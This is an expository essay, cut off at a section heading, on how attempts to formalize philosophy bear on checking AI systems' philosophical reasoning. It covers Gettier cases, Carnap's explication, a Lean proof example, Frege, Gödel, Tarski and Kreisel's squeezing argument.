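# Lessons from attempts to formalize philosophy for checking the philosophical reasoning of AI systems

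## What it means to formalize a philosophical question

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the German philosopher and mathematician, hoped to end disputes by arithmetic. He argued that if people could write their thoughts in a language with exact rules, two philosophers who disagreed would have no more reason to quarrel than two accountants, because they could calculate who was right. In papers of 1679 he tried a version of this scheme, in which each simple concept gets a prime number and each compound concept gets the product of its parts' numbers. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", taken to mean "rational animal", is 6, and "all humans are animals" comes out true because 2 divides 6. The arithmetic works, but Leibniz never had the list of simple concepts, or a way to convince a doubter that "human" really is made up of "rational" and "animal".

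To formalize a concept, claim or argument is to state it in a language whose exact rules determine what follows from it. Philosophers and logicians have attempted this many times since Leibniz, with results ranging from near-universal agreement to failure.

AI gives people a new reason to pursue the old hope of formalizing philosophy. People will ask AI systems philosophical questions, such as which beings can suffer or what the living owe to future generations, and some systems will have to act on an answer even if nobody asked. Many of those answers will be hard for people to check. This problem is manageable in mathematics because software can check a proof step by step even when no human can follow all of it, but nobody has a comparable way to check an argument about what is fair.

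Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, attributes the difficulty to the nature of philosophy. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as trying to answer confusing questions, or questions for which people have no other established method. Dai compares it with mathematics, which resembles NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A proof settles a mathematical debate, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing flaws. But perhaps no number of rounds is always enough to settle a philosophical debate, because people keep producing counterarguments and an onlooker cannot tell whether the currently favored position is final. Dai worries that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas could waste most of the future's potential.

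One reader commented on the post that philosophers are good at posing questions and at separating out parts for a science to answer, but bad at answering questions. Whether or not that is true, people tend to stop counting a question as philosophy once there is a reliable method for answering it. This biases the record of formalization, because its biggest successes now look like logic or computer science.

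Dai's earlier post *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013) describes three ways to build an AI that gets philosophical questions right. The builders could solve all the problems themselves and program in the answers, but they would have to foresee every problem the AI will ever meet. They could instead build what Dai calls a black-box metaphilosophical AI, which uses the minds of human philosophers to work out answers, without needing to understand what those philosophers are doing. (Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress.) Or they could build a white-box metaphilosophical AI, for which they would have to understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm.

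Dai thought the white-box approach might be the most promising, but saw little reason for optimism because few people had tried it and there was no visible progress. Each piece of philosophy that someone formalizes is a small part of the white box. A black box is hard to test or debug because people don't understand how it works. Dai pointed out in 2019 that training a machine-learning system to imitate philosophers has the same problem, since nobody can tell whether the imitation will reach the same answers without understanding the original process.

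### Conceptual analysis and the Gettier case

Before a philosophical question can go into a formal language, somebody has to decide what its words are to mean. One way to do this is conceptual analysis, the search for conditions that match an existing concept in every possible case. The most heavily worked example is knowledge. According to a definition that philosophers often call traditional, a person S knows that P if and only if

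- P is true,
- S believes that P, and
- S is justified in believing that P.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) explains that a proper analysis should be a necessary truth. Its two sides should match in every possible case, including cases that have never come up, so imaginary cases are fair tests of it.

Edmund Gettier showed in a three-page paper, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), that the conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. He assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that someone who is justified in believing P and correctly deduces Q from it is also justified in believing Q. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence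 that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

In fact Smith will get the job, and Smith, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. So the sentence he deduced is true. He is also justified in believing it, because he deduced it from something he had strong evidence for. But he does not know it, because it is true on account of the coins in his own pocket, and he based his belief on a count of the coins in Jones's.

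A companion case depends on the word "or". Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks Barcelona at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, and Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona.

According to the definition, justified true belief is always knowledge. Smith has a justified true belief but not knowledge, so the definition is false. A computer could check that inference at once. But the inference depends on the judgment that Smith does not know, which the reader has to supply because neither logic nor the definition does.

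The obvious repair is to add a fourth condition, that S must not have inferred the belief from anything false. This handles Smith's case but not James's, which comes from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. James looks across a field at a robot dog that nobody could tell from a real one by sight, and believes that there is a dog in the field. A real dog happens to be hidden from view a few feet away. James did not infer his belief from anything false, but it is true only by luck. Henry is lucky in a similar way when he drives through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at its only real barn.

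Other repairs required infallible evidence or were meant to rule out luck directly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* notes that people sometimes ignore the challenge because they are frustrated by so many possibly failed attempts to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in January 2026, still reports that no analysis has been widely accepted.

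Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), concludes that no such analysis exists. He points to the repeated failure of attempts to find one, and argues that a concept can have necessary conditions without being a sum of them. For example, everything red is coloured, but nobody expects to define "red" as "coloured" plus a further condition that doesn't itself refer to redness. Similarly, knowing may require truth and belief without being true belief plus something else. Williamson treats knowing as a mental state in its own right, and argues that denying it that status without good theoretical reasons is special pleading.

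Attempts to define "know" are a discouraging precedent. The word is one of the most common verbs in English, and people use it without trouble, but decades of work by specialists have not produced a definition that withstands counterexamples.

### Carnap's alternative: explication

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the logician Rudolf Carnap described a method he called explication, which replaces an inexact concept (the explicandum) with an exact one (the explicatum) that serves the same purposes better. The new concept does not have to match the old one in every case.

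Carnap named four things to look for in an explicatum. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) applies them to Carnap's own example, temperature, for which the explicandum is "warmer" as people judge it by feel. Temperature is similar to the explicandum because things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature. It is exact because thermometers give explicit rules for its use. It is fruitful, by which Carnap meant that scientists can use it to state many general laws, such as the ideal gas law. It is also simple, though for Carnap simplicity only decides between candidates that do equally well on the other three.

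Similarity can give way to the other aims. People used to class whales and seals as fish. Zoologists excluded them, and Gustafsson (2007) recounts that Carnap uses the Latin word *Piscis* for the new concept to avoid confusion with the old one. The new concept is more fruitful because zoologists can state far more true generalizations about *Piscis* than about everything that swims. The objection that whales are obviously fish doesn't show an error in the zoologists' concept. This is the main difference from conceptual analysis, where a single clear counterexample refutes the analysis.

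In 2006 the International Astronomical Union did something similar with the word "planet". Astronomers had found Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, and had no agreed definition to settle whether it was the tenth planet. The union's assembly decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Under this definition, neither Eris nor Pluto is a planet.

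An explication of this kind is a decision, which can be better or worse for a purpose but not correct or incorrect. Maher (2007) points out in *Explication Defended* that the definition in an explication defines only the new concept (the explicatum), so it cannot be wrong about the old one (the explicandum). An explication can still fail if the explicator has treated two different concepts as one, or if the new concept differs from the old in ways that stop it from serving the same purpose.

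Carnap's criteria are themselves rather inexact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* notes that he explained none of them fully. Fruitfulness, for instance, cannot be measured by counting laws, because anyone can turn one law into endlessly many by trivial rewording.

### Does explication change the subject?

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication does not solve philosophical problems. He argued that these problems typically arise from the concepts of ordinary life, so to lay down rules for a different concept is "to change the subject". He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who wishes he understood the human heart.

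Pinder argues that this slogan understates the objection. Everyday concepts serve many purposes that scientific ones do not, and the puzzles arise from those purposes. For example, the same bowl of water can feel warm to one person and cold to another, which raises the question of whether the water is really neither. A thermometer reading doesn't answer that question. In Strawson's view, a philosopher who wants to solve such a puzzle must also explain how sensible people came to be puzzled, which requires continued attention to the everyday concept.

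Carnap replied by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a precision cutting instrument, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use the pocketknife. Carnap also held that many traditional problems exist only because ordinary language is imprecise, so a more precise language removes them.

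Maher, who is on Carnap's side, thinks this answer fails. Nobody blames the bacteriologist, but only because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, which stands for the ordinary concept. Some people do have a question about the ordinary concept. They want to know whether a piece of evidence makes a theory more probable in the ordinary sense of "probable", and defining a new mathematical function with the same name does not answer that.

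Maher's own defence is more modest. To investigate whether an ordinary-language sentence S is true, a philosopher builds exact concepts, uses them to write a counterpart S′, and proves or disproves S′. This helps in three ways, though it does not settle whether S is true. The attempt to write S′ often shows that S was ambiguous or incomplete. If the exact concepts have matched the ordinary ones in other cases, there is some reason to expect S and S′ to agree here too. Finally, the philosopher can translate the proof about S′ back into ordinary language and check whether it is still convincing.

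Maher's example is a claim by the French philosopher Jean Nicod that evidence that something is both F and G confirms the law "All F are G", where "confirms" means "raises the probability of". An exact version of this claim must specify the background evidence, because whether evidence confirms a law depends on what one already knew. Nicod had not specified it, so Maher assumed there was none. Experts had disagreed about the claim in that form, with Carl Hempel for it and I. J. Good against it. Maher defined an exact counterpart of confirmation and proved that the exact version of Nicod's claim is false. He then put the proof back into qualitative terms and judged that it made intuitive sense.

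"Confirm" is also ambiguous, as Carnap found in his own book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he admitted in the preface to the second edition that parts of the first had failed to separate two notions. "Evidence E confirms hypothesis H" can mean that H is probable given E, with P(H | E) above some threshold, or that E makes H more probable than before, with P(H | E) greater than P(H). A test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 to 10 per cent confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense, because the disease is still improbable. Hempel had shown that a few plausible-looking principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. This absurd result comes from combining principles that hold for one notion with principles that hold for the other.

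Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, raise a dilemma for Maher. If the exact concept differs much from the ordinary one, a proof about S′ may not carry over to S. If it hardly differs, the proof about S′ was unnecessary because one could have argued about S directly.

The part about large differences is right, so every use of the method needs an argument that the two concepts agree where it matters. The part about small differences is weaker, because two concepts can agree on every case anyone cares about and still differ in how easily people can catch a mistake in reasoning with them. That difference matters a good deal to someone who has to judge a long argument produced by an AI system, though it may matter little to a philosopher who trusts their own informal argument.

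### Five questions about a formalized argument

"Is this argument correct?" runs together several questions that call for different kinds of evidence:

1. Does the conclusion follow from the premises?
2. Are the premises consistent, so that they could all be true together?
3. Is the formalization faithful, so that it means what the ordinary argument meant?
4. Are the premises true?
5. Is the chosen concept the right one for the purpose?

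An everyday argument shows how far apart they are. Over dinner Anna's brother asks her five times to lend him her car, and in the end she promises. The next morning she reasons that promises made under pressure are not binding, that she made this one under pressure, and that it is therefore not binding. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the argument looks like this:

```
theorem anna (Promise : Type)
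    (Pressured Binding : Promise → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ p, Pressured p → ¬ Binding p)
    (a : Promise) (dinner : Pressured a) :
    ¬ Binding a :=
  rule a dinner
```

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a formal proof. The lines before the last one introduce promises, two properties a promise can have, Anna's general rule, her particular promise, the fact that she made it under pressure, and the conclusion. The last line is the proof, which applies the rule to that promise and that fact. A small core program in Lean compares each step with a fixed list of rules of inference and rejects the proof if there is a gap. Lean accepts this proof, which settles that the conclusion follows from the premises. If Anna had said only "I was under pressure, so it isn't binding", Lean would have accepted no proof until somebody wrote down the general rule.

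Consistency needs a separate check. Suppose Anna also holds that every promise is binding. Her premises now imply that this promise both is and is not binding, and in standard logic any claim follows from a contradiction, even one unrelated to promises. Lean would accept a proof of such a claim, since each step obeys the rules. To show that the original premises are consistent, one can describe a situation in which they all hold, such as a world with a single promise, made under pressure and not binding. Lean can check that the premises hold there. With richer premises, people may find neither such a situation nor a contradiction.

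Lean cannot check whether a formalization is faithful to the original argument. When Anna accepts the rule, she is probably thinking of threats, but what happened at dinner was pestering. The formal version uses one symbol, `Pressured`, for both, and the proof depends on this. If the rule used `Threatened` and the report of the dinner used `Pestered`, the proof would fail. Lean cannot help choose between these versions because the meanings of the names play no part in the check, and replacing `Pressured` with `Purple` throughout would give the same result.

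Suppose that "pressure" means threats throughout. Witnesses to the dinner could then establish whether the brother threatened Anna, but whether the rule is true is an ethical question. Many people would say that a peace treaty binds a defeated country even if it signed under threat of more bombing. If they are right, the rule is false. Like Gettier's refutation, this one relies on a judgment about a case, and that judgment comes from outside the formal system.

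The remaining issue is the choice of concept, since the formal version makes `Binding` a yes-or-no matter. Contract law does roughly the same with its doctrine of duress, which is a fair example of explication because it gives courts a workable test for which agreements not to enforce. Anna doesn't need a test for courts, because her brother is not going to sue. She may want to know how much she owes him for a half-hearted promise, and whether lending him the car for one afternoon would be enough. An obligation that comes in degrees would suit that purpose better, and Lean would check the new argument as readily as it checked the old one.

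## Valid inference and truth: Frege, Tarski, Gödel and Kreisel

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. Logicians have formalized validity more successfully than almost any other philosophical notion, and proof assistants depend on their work. Formalizing it took most of a century, and one of the most careful attempts turned out to be inconsistent.

### What Frege added to Aristotle

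Aristotle's logic covers arguments such as "All whales are mammals, all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air". Each sentence links a subject to a predicate with a word such as "all", "some" or "no". The German mathematician Gottlob Frege wanted to realize Leibniz's idea of an exact language for reasoning. In his *Begriffsschrift* ("concept-script") of 1879, he dropped the division into subject and predicate.

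Frege analyzed "John loves Mary" as a relation with two places, filled by the two names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* explains that this analysis lets a single rule cover the inferences from "John loves Mary" to "Something loves Mary" and to "John loves something". Under that rule, one can replace a name with a variable and put "some x is such that" in front. Aristotelian logic needs a different rule for each inference, because John is the subject and Mary is not.

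Phrases like "some x is such that" and "every x is such that" are quantifiers, written ∃x and ∀x. They can stand inside one another, and Aristotle's logic has no general way to handle that. Suppose that a hotel has a master key. If x stands for keys, y for doors, and Oxy means that x opens y, one can reason as follows:

1. ∃x ∀y Oxy (some key opens every door)
2. ∀y Oay (call that key a)
3. Oab (let b be any door you like, so a opens b)
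4. ∃x Oxb (so some key opens b)
5. ∀y ∃x Oxy (b could have been any door, so for every door there is a key that opens it)

The reverse inference is invalid, because in a hotel where each door has its own key, line 5 is true and line 1 is false. The same mistake is harder to see in "Everything has a cause, so something is the cause of everything". In Frege's logic, the premise and conclusion of that argument visibly differ in the order of their quantifiers.

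Frege also defined a proof as a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. Logicians still use essentially this definition. This definition is useful because a person or a machine can check a proof without understanding what it is about.

### An exact theory that was inconsistent

Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic alone. For this purpose he added a new kind of object to his later system, *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1893 and 1903). Every concept F has an extension, εF, which is roughly the set of things that fall under F. Frege's Basic Law V determines when two extensions are the same:

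εF = εG if and only if ∀x (Fx ↔ Gx)

In words, two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both. In June 1902, while Frege's second volume was in press, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell’s Paradox* derives within Frege's system.

Let R be the concept "is the extension of some concept that it does not fall under". The set of all teacups falls under R, because it is the extension of "teacup" and is not a teacup. Let r be the extension of R. Does r fall under R?

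- Suppose it does. Then r is the extension of some concept F that r does not fall under. R and F have the same extension, so by Law V the same things fall under both. Since r does not fall under F, it does not fall under R.
- Suppose it does not. Then r is the extension of a concept that it does not fall under, namely R. That is all it takes to fall under R, so r does fall under R.

Each answer implies the opposite, so the system is inconsistent and one can prove anything in it, including that 0 = 1. Frege replied that his Law V was false and hurriedly added a replacement in an appendix. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell's Paradox*, the replacement can hold only if there is at most one object. Frege's system contains two, the truth values True and False, so the repaired system is inconsistent too.

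Frege had justified every step, and a proof assistant programmed with his axioms would have accepted his proofs. Nine years after the first volume was published, Russell refuted the theory in a few lines. He could do this because the theory was exact, which also meant that Frege could not answer that he had meant something else. A vaguer theory of sets might have survived much longer.

Mathematicians repaired the theory by restricting which sets exist. Ernst Zermelo published axioms of this kind in 1908, and later versions of them are now the standard foundation of mathematics. Nobody has found a contradiction in them despite heavy use, which is good evidence, but not proof, that they are consistent.

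### Hilbert's programme and the incompleteness theorems

In the 1920s, the German mathematician David Hilbert developed a programme to formalize all of mathematics and then prove that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. The proof was to use only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, which even sceptics about infinite sets would accept. Hilbert also expected that every mathematical question could be answered.

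Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 ended the programme in this form. Let T be a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Gödel gave each formula and each proof a code number, which turns claims about what T proves into claims about numbers, and T can express those. He then constructed a sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ T does not prove G

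Suppose T proved G. T can verify any particular proof, so it would also prove "T proves G". But from G and the equivalence it would prove "T does not prove G", which would make T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to "T does not prove G". T cannot prove the negation of G either, unless it proves something false about numbers.

The second theorem comes from carrying out this argument inside T. T can prove "if T is consistent, then G". If T could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do. On the usual understanding, Hilbert's elementary reasoning is only part of ordinary arithmetic, so it cannot prove the consistency of arithmetic, let alone that of the theory of infinite sets.

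Weaker versions of the programme survived. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic by adding one stronger principle of induction to elementary reasoning. Someone who doubts arithmetic may also doubt that principle, although it is a different assumption.

The theorems are less of an obstacle to checking philosophical arguments than people sometimes suppose, because most such arguments need no arithmetic and, as with Anna's, one can often show that their premises are consistent. But the theorems matter for any attempt to base a whole system of thought on axioms that are meant to prove their own consistency.

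### Tarski's definition of truth

Replacing "T proves" with "is true" in Gödel's sentence produces the ancient liar paradox, a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not true. Such a sentence is true if and only if it is not true. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski wanted a definition of truth that avoided this contradiction, and in a 1933 work he began by setting a test that any definition of truth should pass.

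The test is called Convention T. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions* explains, one must be able to derive from the definition every sentence of the form

s is true if and only if ψ

where s names a sentence and ψ is that sentence's translation into the language of the definition. For a definition of truth in German, one instance is "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Corcoran and Weber, in *Tarski’s Convention T*, stress a second condition, that the definition must also imply that only sentences are true.

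People can accept these T-sentences before they know which sentences are true. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, someone who doesn't know whether every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes can still be sure that Goldbach's conjecture is true if and only if every such number is. Tarski could therefore say in advance what would count as a successful definition of truth. People who tried to define knowledge never had such a standard and could only wait for the next counterexample.

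A language has infinitely many sentences, so the definition cannot be a list. Tarski built it up from the parts of sentences instead. The difficulty is that "x opens y" is neither true nor false until x and y stand for something. He therefore first defined what it is for an assignment of objects to variables to satisfy a formula. In the version that Gómez-Torrente (2023), in *Notes to Alfred Tarski*, sets out, the clauses for complex formulas work like this:

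- An assignment satisfies "not A" if it does not satisfy A.
- It satisfies "if A then B" if it does not satisfy A or does satisfy B.
- It satisfies "for every x, A" if A is satisfied by every assignment that differs from it at most in what it gives to x.

Simple formulas need their own clauses. For example, an assignment satisfies "x opens y" if the object it assigns to x opens the object it assigns to y. A sentence is true if every assignment satisfies it. One can derive the T-sentence for any sentence of the language by working through the clauses.

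The definition itself belongs to a richer language than the one it is about, and Tarski proved that this is unavoidable. Suppose that a consistent theory, in a language rich enough for arithmetic, had a formula True for the truths of that same language. Gödel's method yields a sentence λ for which the theory proves

λ ↔ ¬True(λ)

and if True passes Convention T, the theory also proves

True(λ) ↔ λ

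Together these imply that λ is true if and only if it is not, so no formula of the language defines truth for that language. Its truth can be defined only in a stronger language, whose own truth can be defined only in a still stronger one. Wei Dai has used this limit in an argument against formal theories of induction.

English seems to break the rule, since its speakers call English sentences true. Tarski did not think truth could be defined exactly and consistently for everyday language. Saul Kripke showed in 1975 that a language can contain its own truth predicate if some sentences, including the liar, are neither true nor false. But such a language cannot express that the liar is not true without bringing the paradox back. Tarski's definition therefore works for formal languages, but philosophers still disagree about the liar in English.

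### Consequence and Gödel's completeness theorem

In 1936 Tarski used the same ideas to define logical consequence. In the modern version, a model is a set of objects and an interpretation of the names and predicates, while words such as "not" and "every" keep their usual meaning. A model of a set of premises is one in which they are all true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model-Theoretic Conceptions* defines a sentence X as following from a set of premises K exactly when X is true in every model of K. A model of K in which X is false is a countermodel. The hotel with a separate key for each door is a countermodel to the inference from line 5 to line 1.

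This gives two exact notions of a good inference, one that the rules lead from the premises to the conclusion and the other that there is no countermodel. In his 1929 dissertation, Gödel proved that the two notions coincide for first-order logic, in which quantifiers range over objects but not over their properties. He did this by proving completeness, which means that the rules lead to every conclusion that has no countermodel.

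A later proof by Leon Henkin is easier to follow. Suppose that X cannot be derived from K by the rules. Then K and "not X" together yield no contradiction. Henkin lists all the sentences of the language and goes through them in order, adding to K and "not X" either the sentence or its negation, whichever keeps the collection free of contradiction. Whenever he adds a sentence that begins "some x is such that", he also adds a new name for an example. The finished collection is a complete description of a subject matter, and he builds a model from the names in it. K is true in that model and X is false, so it is a countermodel.

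The names form a numbered list, so the objects in the model can be natural numbers. This completeness result is compatible with Gödel's later incompleteness theorem because the two use "complete" in different senses. First-order rules are complete in that they can derive everything that follows from the axioms, while arithmetic is incomplete in that its axioms neither prove nor refute some statements.

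### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Derivability and the absence of countermodels are both formal notions. Mathematicians judged arguments valid or invalid long before anyone defined either, and it is not obvious that their informal notion of validity agrees with the formal ones. Informally, a valid sentence is true in every structure, whether or not that structure is a set. But a model has to be a set, and the universe of all sets is not one. So a sentence might be true in every model but false of the universe of sets, and so pass Tarski's test without being valid.

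Georg Kreisel, an Austrian-born logician, ruled this out in 1967. Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, reconstruct his argument. It concerns sentences of first-order logic:

1. If a sentence is derivable, it is intuitively valid, because the axioms are valid and the rules lead only from valid sentences to valid sentences.
2. If a sentence is intuitively valid, it has no countermodel, because a countermodel is a structure in which it is false.
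3. If a sentence has no countermodel, it is derivable. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

Each property implies the next and the last implies the first, so exactly the same sentences have all three. The philosopher Hartry Field later named this a squeezing argument. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, illustrates the idea with height. Everybody who is at least seven foot six is tall, and nobody under four foot six is, but "tall" is vague in the wide gap between those heights. In first-order logic, the completeness theorem rules out such a gap.

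Kreisel compared this kind of reasoning to a "philosophical proof". It goes beyond Carnap's method of explication because Kreisel argued that the exact concept applies to precisely the same cases as the informal one. A proof about the exact concept therefore also holds for the informal concept, a step that Maher had to leave to judgment.

The argument takes several things for granted:

- The rules of classical logic really do preserve validity. Nothing in the argument would persuade somebody who rejects one of them.
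- The informal notion is definite enough to reason about. Smith doubts that there is a single intuitive notion, and asks whether "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid. He first narrows the notion to validity in virtue of form, where only the logical words keep their meaning. This version is still informal and somewhat vague, but the squeeze then fixes exactly which inferences it covers.
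- Models count among the structures that the informal notion is about.
- The completeness theorem is true. Eastaugh (2026), in *From foundations to applications*, points out that it requires sets that no computer program could produce, because for some consistent theories no program can make all the choices in a construction like Henkin's. Anyone who accepts Kreisel's premises must therefore accept that such sets exist.
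- The sentences are already in a first-order language. The argument has no bearing on whether somebody has translated an English sentence into that language correctly.

The assumption about sets is fairly mild. Eastaugh notes that the completeness theorem is equivalent, over a weak base theory, to weak König's lemma, which says that a tree of yes-or-no choices with infinitely many nodes has an infinite path. Harvey Friedman showed that adding this lemma to the base theory proves no claims of the form "this program always halts" that Hilbert's elementary reasoning, as logicians usually understand it, doesn't already prove. So a surviving part of Hilbert's programme covers the mathematics behind Kreisel's argument.

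The mathematician Timothy Chow made a more general objection in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* (Chow, 2016). He argued that only the part of a squeezing argument about exact concepts is mathematics, since somebody still has to affirm that the informal concept lies between them. He is right, and a proof assistant could check only the third step. But the first two steps are much easier to accept than the conclusion. Before the argument, a sceptic could accept that the rules are sound and still wonder whether they miss some valid inferences. Afterwards, a sceptic who rejects the conclusion also has to reject one of two claims that hardly anyone doubts.

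A squeezing argument needs an informal concept with exact limits on both sides and a theorem that the limits meet. Dean and Kurokawa mention proposals to use such arguments for two other theses, one about which functions people can compute at all and one about which they can compute in a reasonable time. Few concepts outside logic and computing have been found to meet these requirements, and nobody has a comparable theorem for fairness or knowledge.

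### Where the success stops

John Etchemendy argued in *The Concept of Logical Consequence* (1990) that Tarski's analysis is mistaken even where it gives the right results. Whether a sentence has a countermodel depends on which models there are. If only ten things existed, counting sets, then "there are at most ten things" would be true in every model, so it would be a logical truth under Tarski's definition, though it obviously isn't one. This problem doesn't arise in practice because set theory supplies infinitely many objects, but that fact about sets does not explain why a conclusion must be true if its premises are.

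Bianchetti (2011) replies that Tarski did not miss the intuitive concept of consequence, because intuition does not determine a single one. Kreisel's argument shows that, in first-order logic, the arguments that count as valid under Tarski's definition are exactly the valid ones, even if the definition does not explain why they are valid. That is enough for checking arguments, but it may not satisfy a philosopher who wants to know what validity is.

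The squeeze is also not available for second-order logic, which has quantifiers over properties as well as objects. Frege's own logic was of this kind. These quantifiers make it possible to write axioms for arithmetic whose models all have the same structure as the natural numbers. A sentence of arithmetic then follows from the axioms if and only if it is true. If second-order logic had a complete set of checkable rules, a computer could list every truth of arithmetic by working through all the proofs, which would contradict Gödel's incompleteness theorem. So there is no such set of rules, and the third step of the squeeze fails.

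Henkin restored completeness by letting the second-order quantifiers range over only some of the properties, but then the axioms no longer single out the natural numbers. When the quantifiers range over all properties, there is a second-order sentence that is valid if and only if the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is true. Kreisel thought the hypothesis had a definite truth value. But according to *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022), he thought the usual argument for this, which assumes that second-order logic is itself definite, might be circular.

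Rival logics raise doubts about the first step. Intuitionists, who hold that a mathematical claim is true only if one can construct a proof of it, do not accept that every claim is either true or false. One short classical proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational has two cases. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational. An intuitionist objects that the proof doesn't establish which of the two is the example.

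Dean and Kurokawa quote Stephen Read's observation that supporters of other logics can also use Kreisel's argument if they have a completeness proof for their own rules. The argument shows that a logic captures its supporters' notion of validity, but it cannot settle disputes between supporters of different logics. This is a limited problem in practice because classical logicians accept every proof in standard intuitionistic logic. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses, so a reader can see whether it depends on classical assumptions.

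The word "if" causes more trouble in everyday arguments. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Logic* (2023) explains, Frege defined "if B then A" by listing the four combinations in which A and B can be true or false, and excluding only the one where B is true and A is false. By this definition, every conditional with a false first part is true. Suppose that Ben is an atheist who never prays, and consider this argument:

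- If God does not exist, then it is not the case that if Ben prays, his prayers will be answered.
- Ben does not pray.
- Therefore, God exists.

Ben would accept both premises. With Frege's meaning of "if", they imply that God exists, and Lean would accept the proof. Since Ben does not pray, "if Ben prays, his prayers will be answered" is true. The second half of the first premise denies this and is therefore false. The premise can then be true only if its first half, "God does not exist", is false too.

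According to *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), the logicians Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda count a formula as an adequate version of a sentence only if the valid argument forms containing it correspond to clear ordinary-language arguments that people judge correct. The formula for the first premise of the argument about Ben fails this standard, because the argument is valid in form but absurd in English.

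Paul Grice defended Frege's "if" by suggesting that it gives the literal meaning of the English word, and that some examples sound odd only because they break the rules of helpful conversation. That works for "If the moon is made of cheese, then 2 + 2 = 4", which is strange to assert but could be true. It is less convincing for Ben, since he would have to be wrong about his first premise just because he does not pray. In Robert Stalnaker's 1968 theory, "if Ben prays, his prayers will be answered" is true if they are answered in the possible situation where Ben prays that is otherwise most like the actual one. The argument is then invalid, as it should be, but somebody has to judge which situation is most similar.

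Mathematicians rarely have to choose between these theories, because Frege's "if" works well for them. But arguments about blame, promises and risky decisions often depend on what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, and the theory of "if" we choose can determine whether their conclusions follow.

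## Computability: Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure

A proof assistant can check a given proof. Finding out whether a proof exists is a separate problem, and in the 1920s David Hilbert's group hoped for a mechanical way to solve it. In their 1928 logic textbook, Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that decides, in finitely many steps, whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. They considered this decision problem (*Entscheidungsproblem*) the main problem of mathematical logic. By Gödel's completeness theorem, the procedure would also decide which formulas have proofs.

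A solution to the Entscheidungsproblem would have let Leibniz's two disputants calculate whether a conclusion followed from premises they shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* describes the high hopes for such a procedure. Heinrich Behmann, a member of Hilbert's group, compared it to the philosophers' stone, and his colleague Moses Schönfinkel thought it would solve all problems, not just mathematical ones. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy expected that there was no such procedure and was glad, because it would have put mathematicians out of work.

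Logicians solved parts of the problem. Truth tables decide formulas without quantifiers, and Leopold Löwenheim showed in 1915 how to decide formulas in which each predicate applies to one thing at a time, such as those in Anna's argument about her promise. Nobody found a method that also covered all formulas with relations, such as "x opens y".

To prove a negative answer to the decision problem, mathematicians needed an exact definition of "procedure", because a negative answer is a claim about all possible procedures, including those nobody has thought of. A positive answer would not have required a definition, because somebody could have presented a procedure and other mathematicians would have recognized it as one. In 1927, John von Neumann suspected that the answer was negative but admitted that he had no clue how to prove it.

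Mathematicians had an informal idea of a mechanical procedure, which they also called an effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such a method consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, and could be carried out by a person with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. This description helps people recognize examples, but it relies on the word "insight", which is no more exact than "mechanical".

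### Why Gödel rejected Church's definition

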